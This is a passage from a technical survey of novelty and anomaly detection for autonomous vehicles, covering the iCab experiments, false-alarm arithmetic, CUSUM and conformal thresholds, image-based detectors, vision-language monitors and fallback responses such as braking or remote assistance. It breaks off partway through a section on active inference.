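The three-standard-deviation rule is usually justified by the Gaussian distribution, in which a value exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations only 0.135% of the time. But distances cannot be negative and tend to have a longer upper tail. If position errors are Gaussian with equal spread in both directions, their length exceeds the threshold in 0.56% of steps, about four times as often. For an arbitrary distribution, the rate is only guaranteed not to exceed 10%.

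### What the iCab experiment measured

In 2020, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reported how their model handled the two situations missing from its training laps: the U-turn in front of a pedestrian and the emergency stop. After the U-turn, the driver continued the patrol in the opposite direction.

The position model reacted to both events. During the U-turn, its innovations rose because the super-states did not cover the vehicle's positions and velocities. During the emergency stop, the signal had two peaks, rising sharply when the vehicle stopped and then gradually returning to normal.

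The researchers summarized accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of abnormal moments flagged against the share of normal moments flagged by mistake as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

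| Particles in the position model | U-turn | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 85.1% |
| 25 | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 96.2% | 96.1% |

Increasing the number of particles from 5 to 50 helped most in the emergency stop. With few particles, the filter may have none in the right super-state even during ordinary driving, and the resulting errors look like anomalies.

These figures come from one vehicle on one route, with two staged events. The recordings contain many measurements, but those within a single U-turn closely resemble one another, so they are far from independent. Both events were also obvious departures from a very regular patrol. The area under the curve averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how well the three-sigma threshold performed or how many false alarms it would produce per hour of patrol.

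### Early detection can lower the score

The 2019 comparison by Zaal and colleagues shows another problem with ROC curves, which can favor a sensor that detects an obstacle later. The Lego robot's ultrasonic distance sensors detected the obstacle well before its wheel encoders or the camera above the course did, yet the camera had the best ROC curve.

Zaal and colleagues attribute the sonar's low accuracy partly to noise and partly to its early detection. An alarm before the labelled manoeuvre counts as a false positive, although it would be the most useful alarm to a vehicle. The sonar also had real weaknesses. Late in the manoeuvre, it measured distances it had also measured during training, and its signal fell while the robot was still going around the obstacle. After the manoeuvre, both sonar and odometry produced some false alarms.

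The researchers chose the external camera's data for the next stage, in which the model learned the new manoeuvre. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but a car on a public road has no overhead camera. A better test for a vehicle would measure how long before the manoeuvre the alarm came and count false alarms separately.

### Thirty-three false alarms an hour

A vehicle that runs one test every 0.11 seconds runs about 32,700 tests an hour. If 0.1% of normal measurements exceed the threshold, it raises about 33 false alarms an hour, or one every 110 seconds. With a three-sigma threshold, a Gaussian score would produce about 44 false alarms an hour, and the longer-tailed position error described above would produce about 184.

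How often false alarms occur depends on the sampling rate as well as the false-positive rate. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses the same 0.1% false-positive rate for an industrial monitor that receives data every ten seconds, so the expected frequency is roughly one false alarm every three hours. The iCab model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% to match that, and about one in 3.3 million to average one false alarm in 100 hours.

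In practice, false alarms cluster because an error at one moment makes an error at the next more likely, so 33 alarms may amount to only a few separate episodes. Testing steering, power, velocity and position separately, each at 0.1%, can produce up to four times as many alarms as testing one signal.

If the vehicle slows down after each alarm, false alarms delay it unnecessarily. They also fill the store of recordings from which engineers later choose training data.

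### Accumulating evidence

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses smaller deviations. Suppose the vehicle in the worked example stops abruptly while every particle still has a speed of 2.0 m/s. The filter predicts 22 cm of progress at every step, and the innovation settles at about 27 cm, which gives an NIS of about 6. With two coordinates, the 1% limit is 9.21, so most single measurements would pass the test. The deviation becomes clear when the software adds up the NIS over nine steps, or about one second, and gets a total of about 52. With a correct model, this total averages 18 and exceeds 42 only once in a thousand times.

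Counting consecutive alarms is an even simpler way to accumulate evidence. The monitor in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) changes a robot's label from "healthy" to "suspect" after a set number of consecutive alarms, and to "fault" after a larger number. It declares no new faults while the filter's uncertainty is high. If each test had a 1% false-positive rate and errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 30 hours at iCab's sampling rate. But errors are not always independent, because a reflected satellite signal can distort many successive positions.

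Sequential change detection puts the idea on a firmer footing. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It needs the distribution f of errors in normal conditions and an assumed distribution g after the change. At each step it updates a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[g(ε) / f(ε)])

where ε is the latest error. (This S is unrelated to the super-state.) Errors more typical of g raise the total, and errors more typical of f lower it. The alarm comes when the total reaches a threshold b. Because the total never falls below zero, a long quiet drive does not delay the next alarm.

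For example, if normal errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change shifts their mean to 1, the logarithm equals ε − 0.5. Five successive errors of 1.5 each add 1.0, so with b = 5 the alarm comes at the fifth step. Each of these errors is only half the size needed to reach a three-sigma threshold.

Engineers judge such a detector by its delay after a real change and by the mean time between false alarms. Raising b makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. A delay of five steps at 0.11 seconds each lasts 0.55 seconds. In that time, iCab travels about a metre at 2 m/s, and a car at 30 m/s travels more than 16 metres.

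### CUSUM on recorded traffic

Recent work on road vehicles instead applies these tests to errors in forecasting how surrounding road users will move. In an early study, *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the best CUSUM variant modelled the errors as a mixture of distributions and detected a change after 3 samples, compared with 8 for a variant that used single distributions.

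A mixture helps because forecasting errors depend on the traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found a low-error and a high-error mode in three public driving datasets. The high-error mode made up 5.9% to 42.3% of the data, depending on the dataset and the forecasting model. A threshold suited to a quiet highway would raise constant alarms at a busy junction, where large errors are normal. Their Mode-Aware CUSUM estimates the current mode from the latest error and keeps a separate running total and threshold for each mode.

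With one forecasting model, the method reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for ordinary CUSUM, 0.76 for a test based on chi-square and 0.72 for one based on standard deviations. In simulations where each mode tended to persist, the average worst-case delay fell from 18.7 steps to 11.2, and the mean time between false alarms rose from about 1,200 steps to 2,240. If the steps were 0.11 seconds apart, however, there would still be a false alarm about every four minutes on average.

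Precision, the share of alarms that are real, also improved but remained low. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds, rose from 0.05 to 0.11 with the same forecasting model. Most alarms at a typical threshold were therefore still false.

CUSUM also requires an assumption about how errors will be distributed after the change, but that distribution is unknown for a condition the vehicle has never met. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) replaced the true distribution with a shifted copy of the normal one. The detection delay grew from 8.2 steps to 12.4, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed. Their alternative avoids the assumption by comparing blocks of recent errors with errors from normal driving. It uses pairs of successive errors, so the detector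 can respond to unusual switching between modes as well as to unusually large errors.

The table shows how often each detector flagged normal data when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the shifted data.

| Recorded traffic | Mode-Aware CUSUM | Block comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Highway (NGSIM) | 36% | 24% |
| Mixed urban (nuScenes) | 43% | 31% |
| Unstructured urban (ApolloScape) | 51% | 39% |

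Both detectors do worst in dense city traffic, where the modes switch most often. Even 24% is far above the 0.1% in the false-alarm calculation, so catching nearly every shift still produces many false alarms.

The 2025 experiments created artificial shifts by altering recorded trajectories from a chosen moment, keeping the changes within the limits of vehicle physics. This provides an exact starting time for measuring the delay, but it does not show how the detector would respond to a first snowfall. The software also cannot score a forecast of the next few seconds until those seconds have passed.

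### Thresholds with a known false-alarm rate

A chi-square threshold is reliable only if the filter estimates its own uncertainty accurately. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) trains a neural network to correct that estimate and tests the result on a simulated vehicle. Over 1,500 test trajectories, 95.4% of the scores fell below the nominal 95% limit and 99.1% below the 99% limit. The filter can then skip measurements that fail the test. Because the scores match the limits so closely, the false-alarm rate is known, but at 32,700 tests an hour, a rate of 0.9% still produces almost 300 false alarms an hour.

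Skipping the measurements with the largest errors makes the remaining errors look smaller than a correct filter's should be. With two coordinates and a 5% limit, the average accepted NIS is about 1.7 instead of 2. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns against judging the filter by the accepted errors as if none had been excluded. An engineer who does so could mistake a filter whose errors are growing for one that is working correctly.

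Conformal prediction takes the threshold directly from data and does not assume Gaussian errors. The engineer records n scores during normal driving that the model did not train on. For a new score, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of recorded scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

and the software raises an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false-positive rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the resulting limit on false positives holds for largely any scoring method, if the assumptions are met. One application is an intrusion detector for a vehicle's internal data network. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), reinterpreting its threshold in this way gave the alarm rate a statistical meaning.

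With n normal scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 scores, which iCab collects in under two minutes. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours requires about 3.3 million scores, or 100 hours of normal driving, which is more than a few laps around a building can provide.

The main assumption of conformal prediction is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution. Consecutive measurements from a moving vehicle violate it because each position depends on the one before. Drift also violates it, since this month's errors may come from a different distribution than last month's. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that after a sudden shift, a prediction set can miss the true value with probability close to one. A novelty detector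 can use these forecasting failures as a sign that conditions have changed.

Slow, harmless drift causes more trouble. As tyres wear, prediction errors may grow until the old threshold produces far more alarms than intended. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) warns that thresholds for inspection robots can also become outdated unless engineers recalibrate them.

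Adaptive conformal inference continuously adjusts the threshold, loosening it slightly after each alarm and tightening it slightly after each step without one, so that the long-run alarm rate returns to its target. This suits gradual changes such as tyre wear but is risky in a long snowstorm, where the threshold would loosen until the vehicle again raised only 33 alarms an hour. The detector would then treat snow as normal, even though the driving model had learned nothing about it.

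*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) explains that a guarantee for a single test or a fixed number of tests does not cover a monitor that runs indefinitely. Some sequential methods provide a guarantee for the whole run, but the paper's version that uses only a recent window of data does not. Its threshold comes from simulations of normal operation and is valid only for a limited period.

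None of these guarantees on false alarms limits missed events. Conformal methods can control misses too, but only if the engineer calibrates for them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that in object detection, the choice of calibrated quantity determines whether the guarantee covers objects the detector never finds.

### Telling a sensor fault from a new situation

Even a correct alarm does not show whether a sensor is faulty or the situation is new. If a sensor is faulty, the vehicle should rely on its other sensors, and engineers should keep the recording out of the training data. A recording of a new situation, however, may be valuable for training.

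The switching model helps because it produces errors at several levels, the lowest being the innovation. At the super-state level, the software compares the predicted probabilities with those the measurements support, often using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Slavic and colleagues found that on iCab data the state-level signal was noisy, while the super-state signal was cleaner but did not identify the cause. Their separate signals for rotation and acceleration did better, showing for instance that the vehicle turned unusually while avoiding a pedestrian. Another signal, for sideways error, rose where the vehicle swerved.

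A further level covers the interaction between vehicles and can separate what is new for the pair from what is new for one vehicle. Thekke Kanapram, Marcenaro and colleagues (2022), in *Graph-Powered Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Abnormality Detection in Ego-Things Network*, had one iCab follow another and modelled each vehicle's wheel speed and how the two speeds changed together. When a pedestrian stopped only the follower, the follower's own signal and the joint signal both rose. The researchers added this event to the model and then tested a stop by both vehicles. The follower's signal stayed low because its model already covered stopping, but the leader's signal and the joint signal rose.

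Comparing sensors is useful for identifying faults. *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations* (2023), which covers water and electricity networks, treats a failing sensor as an anomaly that affects a single measurement. On a vehicle, this principle and the different levels of the model suggest the following interpretations.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Example |
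|---|---|---|
| One sensor disagrees for a long time, and the others match their predictions | Sensor fault | A wheel encoder jams while lidar shows steady progress |
| Position jumps, but wheel speed and steering do not change | Brief measurement error | A building reflects a satellite signal |
| Several sensors deviate together, and a super-state lasts too long | New situation | The vehicle stops for a pedestrian |
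| Turning and acceleration are normal, but super-states follow in an unfamiliar order | Familiar motion in a new context | The vehicle drives the patrol route backwards |

The iCab researchers staged manoeuvres, not sensor faults, so the entries on faults are inferred. The sonar comparison shows how such inferences can fail. Before the robot started to steer, only the sonar readings were unusual, and a rule that treats the one disagreeing sensor as faulty would have dismissed a real obstacle. Disagreement is evidence of a fault only if the other sensors could have observed the same thing, and wheel encoders cannot detect an object ahead.

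Weather makes the distinction even harder to draw. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a storm in which camera measurements intermittently fail the innovation test while the radar works normally. This looks like a camera fault, but the cause is rain. The textbook's immediate remedy in either case is to increase the camera's assumed noise, so that the filter gives its measurements less weight. But the cause matters for learning, because a broken camera needs repair, while recordings of heavy rain may be the data needed to train the next model.

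Direct evidence from the hardware can settle some of these cases. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a monitor that receives an electrical error signal when a drive motor fails, and separately tracks the uncertainty of the vehicle's estimated position. In its simulation, a failed motor changes only that motor's rating. The monitor treats a rise in position uncertainty, which could come from buildings blocking the satellite signal, as a performance problem with no broken part.

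## Detecting novelty in camera and lidar data

The filters described so far handle only a few numbers per time step. Even a 64 × 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and a Kalman filter that used them as its state would need a covariance matrix with about 151 million entries. The filter's linear motion rule works for a vehicle's position, which changes by speed times time, but it would fail for a pixel, which can jump from dark to light when the edge of a building passes across it.

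Neural networks can get around this by predicting the images themselves or by compressing each image into a short code that a filter can handle. The Genoa–Madrid researchers tried both with iCab's camera.

### Predicting motion from appearance, and appearance from motion

The camera model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published in 2020 uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In this model, the generator translates between a camera frame and the optical flow for the same moment, which is a map of how far and in what direction each part of the image moves before the next frame.

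The model pairs two GANs. The first predicts optical flow from a frame, and the second predicts the frame from the flow. Training reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference between each generator's output and the real image, and rewards output that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

A network trained to reproduce its input can learn to copy it, including a pedestrian it has never seen. Copying would be especially easy for these generators because their skip connections carry fine detail directly from the input side of the network to the output side. The translation prevents this shortcut because copying a frame does not produce its optical flow, so the network has to learn how appearance relates to motion.

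When the vehicle is driving, the discriminators measure the prediction error. Each one gives a score to every patch of an image for how real it looks. The software scores the real image and the predicted one, then subtracts:

E_frame = D(real frame, flow) − D(predicted frame, flow)

E_flow = D(real flow, frame) − D(predicted flow, frame)

Here D is the discriminator's map of scores. On a familiar road, the prediction looks about as real as the camera image, so the difference is small, but in an unfamiliar scene the prediction is poor and its score drops. The software averages each difference over the whole image and adds the two averages to get one anomaly score.

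### How the hierarchy grows

The researchers trained the first pair of GANs only on frames in which iCab drove straight along an empty road. Like the no-motion filter in the position model, this pair makes errors that show what remains to be learned. When the researchers ran it on the full patrol, the score was low along the sides of the building but high at the corners, so it treated ordinary curves as abnormal.

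The training procedure uses these errors to add further pairs:

1. Run the current pair on the whole training recording and compute the mismatch at every moment.
2. Group the moments with a self-organizing map, using the discriminator scores and the mismatch.
3. Find the groups whose average mismatch reaches a threshold, again set at the mean plus three standard deviations.
4. Train a new pair of GANs on the original frames and optical flow from each of these groups.
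5. Repeat until no group reaches the threshold.

After the second level was trained, the model classified the entire patrol as normal. Humans guided the training only by choosing straight driving for the first pair. In use, the software reports an anomaly only if every level of the hierarchy classifies the moment as abnormal.

The finished camera model had seven super-states, compared with 115 in the position model. Three occurred on the straights and four at the corners, and they recurred all the way around the building. The camera model therefore describes what the vehicle is doing, such as driving straight or turning, regardless of where it is. It depends less on a particular route than the position model does, but it cannot detect a normal manoeuvre happening in the wrong place.

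The hierarchy was also too slow to keep up with its input, taking about 190 ms to process each frame when a new one arrived every 50 ms. Skipping frames would keep the delay from building up, but a car travelling at 30 m/s would still cover 5.7 metres before the result was ready. Faster processors would help, but every level of the hierarchy has to run, so each new situation learned this way adds computation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggested replacing the separate GANs with a single network that expands gradually.

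### Compressing images into codes

The second approach uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). In *Anomaly Detection in Video Data Based on Probabilistic Latent Space Models*, Slavic, Campo and colleagues used one to turn video frames into codes comparable to low-dimensional data such as position or steering angle.

A VAE has two parts. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution over short codes a, described by a mean and a variance for each number in the code. The decoder turns a code back into an image x̂. In its basic form, training minimizes

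‖x − x̂‖² + KL(q(a|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution q and a standard Gaussian, which penalizes codes that carry unnecessary detail. The sum is a form of free energy, which balances accuracy against complexity.

In *Learning of Linear Video Prediction Models in a Multi-Modal Framework*, Slavic, Alemaw and colleagues (2021) ran the Markov jump particle filter directly on these codes, using iCab's emergency-stop recording. The score was high in every curve because the codes change there in a way that the filter's linear rules cannot predict. The filter also mostly failed to detect the pedestrian.

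### Kalman variational autoencoders

A Kalman variational autoencoder solves this by learning the code and the motion rules together. It keeps the code a for the content of the image and adds a smaller state z for how the content changes. In the iCab model, a has 24 numbers and z has only four. Two equations connect them:

a(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ(t) Cᵢ z(t) + v(t)

z(t+1) = Σᵢ αᵢ(t) Aᵢ z(t) + ω(t)

Each matrix Aᵢ is a linear rule of motion, each Cᵢ converts the motion state into an image code, and v and ω are noise. The weights αᵢ sum to 1 and set how much each rule contributes at time t. A Kalman filter can then predict z, and the decoder can turn that prediction into an expected image.

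The original version of this model sets the weights with a recurrent neural network that looks only at the video. The 2021 version takes them from odometry, the record of the vehicle's own movement. It first groups positions and velocities with growing neural gas, then gives each group a weight that depends on its distance dᵢ from the current odometry state:

αᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

Suppose there are two groups at distances 1 and 3. With n = 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With n = 2, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the nearer group's rule dominates.

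Both versions predicted curves much better than the filter that ran directly on VAE codes. Guidance from odometry also made the sequence of super-states more predictable. The original model put areas on opposite sides of the courtyard into one super-state because they looked alike. With odometry, the entropy of the transition matrix, a measure of uncertainty about the next super-state, fell from 0.484 to 0.188.

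*Emergent self-awareness in multi-sensor physical agents* (Slavic, 2024) compared models with 2, 8, 14, 23 and 70 groups on recordings of a U-turn and of iCab steering around a pedestrian. The models with 8 and 14 groups performed best. The model with two groups merged different kinds of driving, and the one with 70 overfit. The eight groups matched the four sides and four corners of the route, which is how a person would probably divide it.

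But tying the images to a place also made the model sensitive to changes in lighting there. One side of the courtyard was in shadow during training and in sunlight during the emergency-stop test. The guided model reported a strong anomaly along that side, while the original model did not because it could apply what it had learned on another, sunlit side.

### Locating the vehicle by camera

If the model links images to places, it can also estimate the vehicle's position from images. Slavic, Zontone and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vehicle localization in an explainable dynamic Bayesian network framework for self-aware agents*, with position data available during training but only video during the test.

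They compared grouping moments into super-states by odometry alone with grouping them by odometry and image code together. The second method weights the two so that they count equally, even though the image code has many more numbers. In both versions, training also fits a linear conversion for each super-state, from the motion state z to position and velocity.

During the test, each particle carries a super-state, a video state and an odometry state. The filter has no position measurement, so it corrects its prediction with the position estimated from the video, using the usual Kalman equations.

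| Recording | Mean error, odometry super-states | Mean error, joint super-states |
|---|---|---|
| iCab in the courtyard | 1.06 m | 0.98 m |
| Shopping cart in a store (Egocart) | 2.08 m | 1.65 m |
| Drone flying forwards and back | 0.21 m | 0.23 m |
| Drone flying sideways | 1.45 m | 0.87 m |

A filter is useful in the courtyard because its four sides look so similar that searching for the training image with the closest VAE code gave a mean error of 23 metres. The particle filter keeps several possible positions until later images rule some of them out, but in a few validation runs it still placed the vehicle on the opposite side, almost 30 metres away. An image search did better than the filter, with a mean error of 0.72 metres. It used a network pretrained on a large public collection and limited how far the position could jump between frames.

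Processing an iCab image took about 15 ms plus 2 ms per particle, or 115 ms with 50 particles. The 2020 recordings have a frame every 50 ms, so the filter could process them in real time with at most about 17 particles. The store has many intersections and needed more hypotheses, so the filter used 125 particles there and took 550 ms per image.

The 2025 paper does not evaluate the anomaly scores that the same filter can produce, and all its tests took place in the environment used for training. For continual learning, odometry super-states have the advantage that a new visual situation requires relearning only the video model, whereas joint super-states require relearning the odometry model too. However, the mean position error was larger with odometry super-states in three of the four tests. Localization also needed finer super-states than anomaly detection did. The mean error on iCab fell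 from 4.98 metres with eight joint super-states to 0.98 metres with 45.

Alemaw's thesis, also from 2025, extends the guidance to the vehicle's actions as well as its odometry and applies it to interacting vehicles.

### Scores from perception and driving networks

Many current detectors take their novelty score from the large neural networks that road vehicles already run to recognise objects or plan a path. Researchers in this field call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data, which corresponds roughly to a novel state.

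One group of scores measures the network's uncertainty. A classifier produces a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion uses only the differences between logits, which can hide novelty. An object with logits of 12, 3 and 1 gets exactly the same probabilities as one with logits of 3, −6 and −8, with more than 99.9% for the first class in both cases. The MaxLogit score uses the largest logit itself, so the second object, at 3, would count as less familiar than the first, at 12.

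The same scores work on lidar data, where the network classifies individual points in space. Lidar supplies its own light, so shadows matter much less than they do for a camera, but complicated shapes can still cause false alarms. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows MaxLogit and another baseline, RbA, marking tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. In the published examples, the paper's own method avoids this error and still detects armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats. These images were selected, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

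A second group of scores measures distance from the training data inside the network. Engineers record the activations f of an inner layer on familiar data, compute their mean μ and covariance Σ, and score a new input by

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This is the same formula as the normalized innovation squared, with activations in place of the innovation. It needs no list of classes, so it also suits end-to-end driving models, which use a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands.

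Feature distance can detect unusual inputs only if they lie apart from normal ones. *AD$^2$* (2026) examined this for attacks on the cameras of end-to-end driving systems. Images blurred by one type of attack were partly separated from clean images, but images altered by two subtler kinds of tampering were mixed in with the clean ones. *AD$^2$* therefore trained a small detector on examples of the attacks. The detector takes only 0.16 ms per instance, but its accuracy on known attacks is little evidence of how well it would detect an attack or road condition missing from its training data.

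Reconstruction methods have also progressed from scoring whole images to scoring each pixel, so the vehicle can locate the unusual area and check whether it is on the road ahead. *AD4AD* (2026) tests eight visual anomaly detectors of this kind on AnoVox, a dataset designed for road anomalies. Such detectors were already well established in factory inspection and medical imaging.

### Asking whether a scene is unusual

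A scene can be unusual even when every object in it is familiar, as when a truck is carrying traffic lights. A detector that scores each object separately may not flag such a scene. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can in principle use general knowledge to recognise that the lights do not control traffic.

The results depend heavily on the model and the question. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that prompting alone often missed critical anomalies and produced false alarms, and that large proprietary models were too slow and expensive for real-time use. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on frames with and without social anomalies. The model did no better than random guessing on any type of question. When asked what the vehicle should do, it reported anomalies more often in normal frames than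 in abnormal ones.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, describe a monitor that checks whether a vehicle's action suits the scene, since a vehicle can handle the same unusual scene well or badly. The monitor first gives a vision-language model (VLM) a video that hides the outcome and prompts it to name the action the scene requires. A fixed rule then compares the answer with what the vehicle did. The researchers tested the monitor on 235 generated clips from 15 scenario families and compared it with a VLM that judged the video in a single step.

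*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a related system for ships that compares each scene with earlier normal scenes and flags it if the closest match is not similar enough.

| Test | Anomalies flagged | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *SENSE-VAD*, planning questions | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| *SENSE-VAD*, prediction questions | 27.3% | 42.5% |
| Adejumo and colleagues, single step | 53.6% | 7.2% |
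| Adejumo and colleagues, two steps | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| *Foundation models on the bridge*, ships | 100% | About 4% |

The rows come from different data and do not rank the methods. The ship test, for example, was small and used artificially edited images.

Nearly half of the clips in the two-step test were anomalous, a much higher share than in normal driving. If one clip in 1,000 were anomalous, the same error rates would produce about 155 false alarms for every anomaly detected. The monitor could still help engineers search recordings for unusual events, but a vehicle that braked at every alarm would be unusable.

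Speed is another obstacle. The ship system completes an analysis every one to two seconds, including the time for a VLM in the cloud. A car at 30 m/s travels 30 to 60 metres in that time. A smaller model on the vehicle could respond faster, but the *SENSE-VAD* results show that it may be much less capable. Training it further on driving scenes might help, but could also make it forget some of the general knowledge that made it useful.

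### Why image scores mislead

Reconstruction depends on the assumption, stated in *Generative Models for Novelty Detection* (Ravanbakhsh, 2019), that networks trained only on normal data cannot generate abnormal events. This assumption can fail because new objects consist largely of familiar edges, colours and textures. A network that reproduces these well may also reproduce an object it has never seen, so the reconstruction error stays low.

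Novelty may also lie in the car's movement, with nothing unusual in any single image. Slavic tested this on public recordings of a drowsy driver on a secondary road. The car weaved from side to side, but each frame showed an ordinary road that a VAE could reconstruct. Harmless bridges produced the largest reconstruction errors because they were rare and had dark areas and strong contrasts. Overall, plain reconstruction did worse than chance. The odometry-guided Kalman model did significantly better because it also predicts motion, but it still performed very poorly. The test covered part of one drive, and Slavic marked the unusual events by hand.

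Averaging can also lose much of a camera's early warning. In the U-turn test by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the camera score barely changed when the pedestrian first came into view. It rose only once the pedestrian was fully visible and the vehicle had begun to avoid them.

Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 32 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image and produces ten times the normal error there, which raises the image's average error by only 7%. A harmless shadow that covers a quarter of the image and doubles the error there raises the average by 25%. Any threshold on the average error that is low enough to detect the pedestrian will also flag the shadow.

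Scoring an image by its highest-scoring small patch would make the pedestrian stand out, but it creates many more chances for a false alarm. If an image has 900 patches and each has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one will exceed it in 59% of normal images. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the threshold for a patch still has to be much stricter than one for an average.

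More varied training data can reduce the effect of weather and light but may not remove it. For the pedestrian-avoidance test, Slavic trained the model on patrols from different times of day and seasons and added altered copies of the images. Shadows that were missing from the training data still caused two peaks in the score, one before iCab avoided the pedestrian and one after.

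## Choosing an action before the new situation has been learned

A new version of the driving model that covers an unfamiliar situation may take weeks, but the vehicle has to respond within seconds. Liu and colleagues list its few options as slowing down, stopping and swerving, and suggest that engineers use such a list to work out what information the vehicle needs. For an unknown object in the road, its direction and speed matter more than what kind of object it is.

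### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down is usually a good first response because it gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. From 30 m/s, gentle braking at 3 m/s² stops the vehicle in 10 seconds and 150 metres. Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops it in less than 4 seconds and 56 metres, but leaves a following driver much less time to react. At 33 false alarms an hour, a vehicle that braked hard at every alarm could cause more collisions than it prevented.

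Stopping is safe only in a suitable place. On a fast road, drivers behind may realise too late that a vehicle in their lane is stationary, and a vehicle that stops on a level crossing is in danger even if traffic is slow. Pulling over avoids these problems, but the vehicle must first find the edge of the road and check that the shoulder is empty. It relies on the same sensors and models that have just detected unfamiliar conditions. Heavy snow, for example, is a good reason to pull over but also hides the edge of the road.

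### Handing over and asking for help

A car can hand over control to a driver on board, but the driver needs time to take over. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and start steering, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 150 metres in that time. It would reach an unfamiliar object detected 100 metres ahead before the driver was ready. Handover suits conditions that the car can anticipate, such as roadworks marked on its map. In a sudden emergency, the car has to start braking while it alerts the driver.

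A robotaxi has no driver, but it can request help from a remote agent. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. These agents advise the vehicle but do not steer it. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

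One agent for every 43 vehicles may be enough when requests arrive independently, but a snowstorm or a power cut that disables traffic lights affects many vehicles at once. If 300 of them requested help at the same time and each request took two minutes, 70 agents would need ten minutes to handle them all. Vehicles at the end of the queue might spend that time stopped in traffic.

Connection delays may also mean that the remote agent's advice refers to a scene that has already changed. At 13 m/s, a vehicle moves 6.5 metres during a half-second delay. In February 2026, US senator Ed Markey opened an inquiry into remote assistance at seven companies. His office reported that delays varied between them, which suggested that each was setting its own safety limit.

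All seven companies told the inquiry that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo vehicle. A more general reason for doubt is that vehicles request help in situations their models do not cover, where those models are also unreliable for evaluating the advice.

### Acting on the nearest known situation

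A vehicle can also treat an unfamiliar object like the most similar one it knows. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a car that meets an animal resembling a dog reacts as it would to a dog. This works if the two objects are alike in the ways that matter for driving, but a model can find the wrong match. Alemaw trained an image model on simulated driving without pedestrians and then gave it real images from the Madrid campus. The model reconstructed two pedestrians as a vehicle, and a planner relying on that match would predict that they move like a car.

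Liu and colleagues also suggest copying the car in front. If that car drives over an unknown black patch without trouble, the vehicle behind can follow. But the car in front may have better tyres, have more ground clearance or be going more slowly. They also suggest asking a passenger, although the passenger may be asleep or may not know how to drive.

### Active inference

The Genoa–Madrid researchers have tried a more general method called active inference, which uses the vehicle's predictive model to choose actions as well as to detect anomalies. It comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others use it to explain perception and action. In this theory, an agent seeks observations that it expects and prefers. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) gives the examples of a fish, which expects and prefers to be in water, and a human driver, who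 expects and prefers to make progress and avoid collisions.

The method uses two scores. Variational free energy measures how badly the model explains the present:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state (such as the current super-state), q(s) is the vehicle's belief about that state, and p is its model. E_q is the average over the belief q. The formula can also take this form:

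F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

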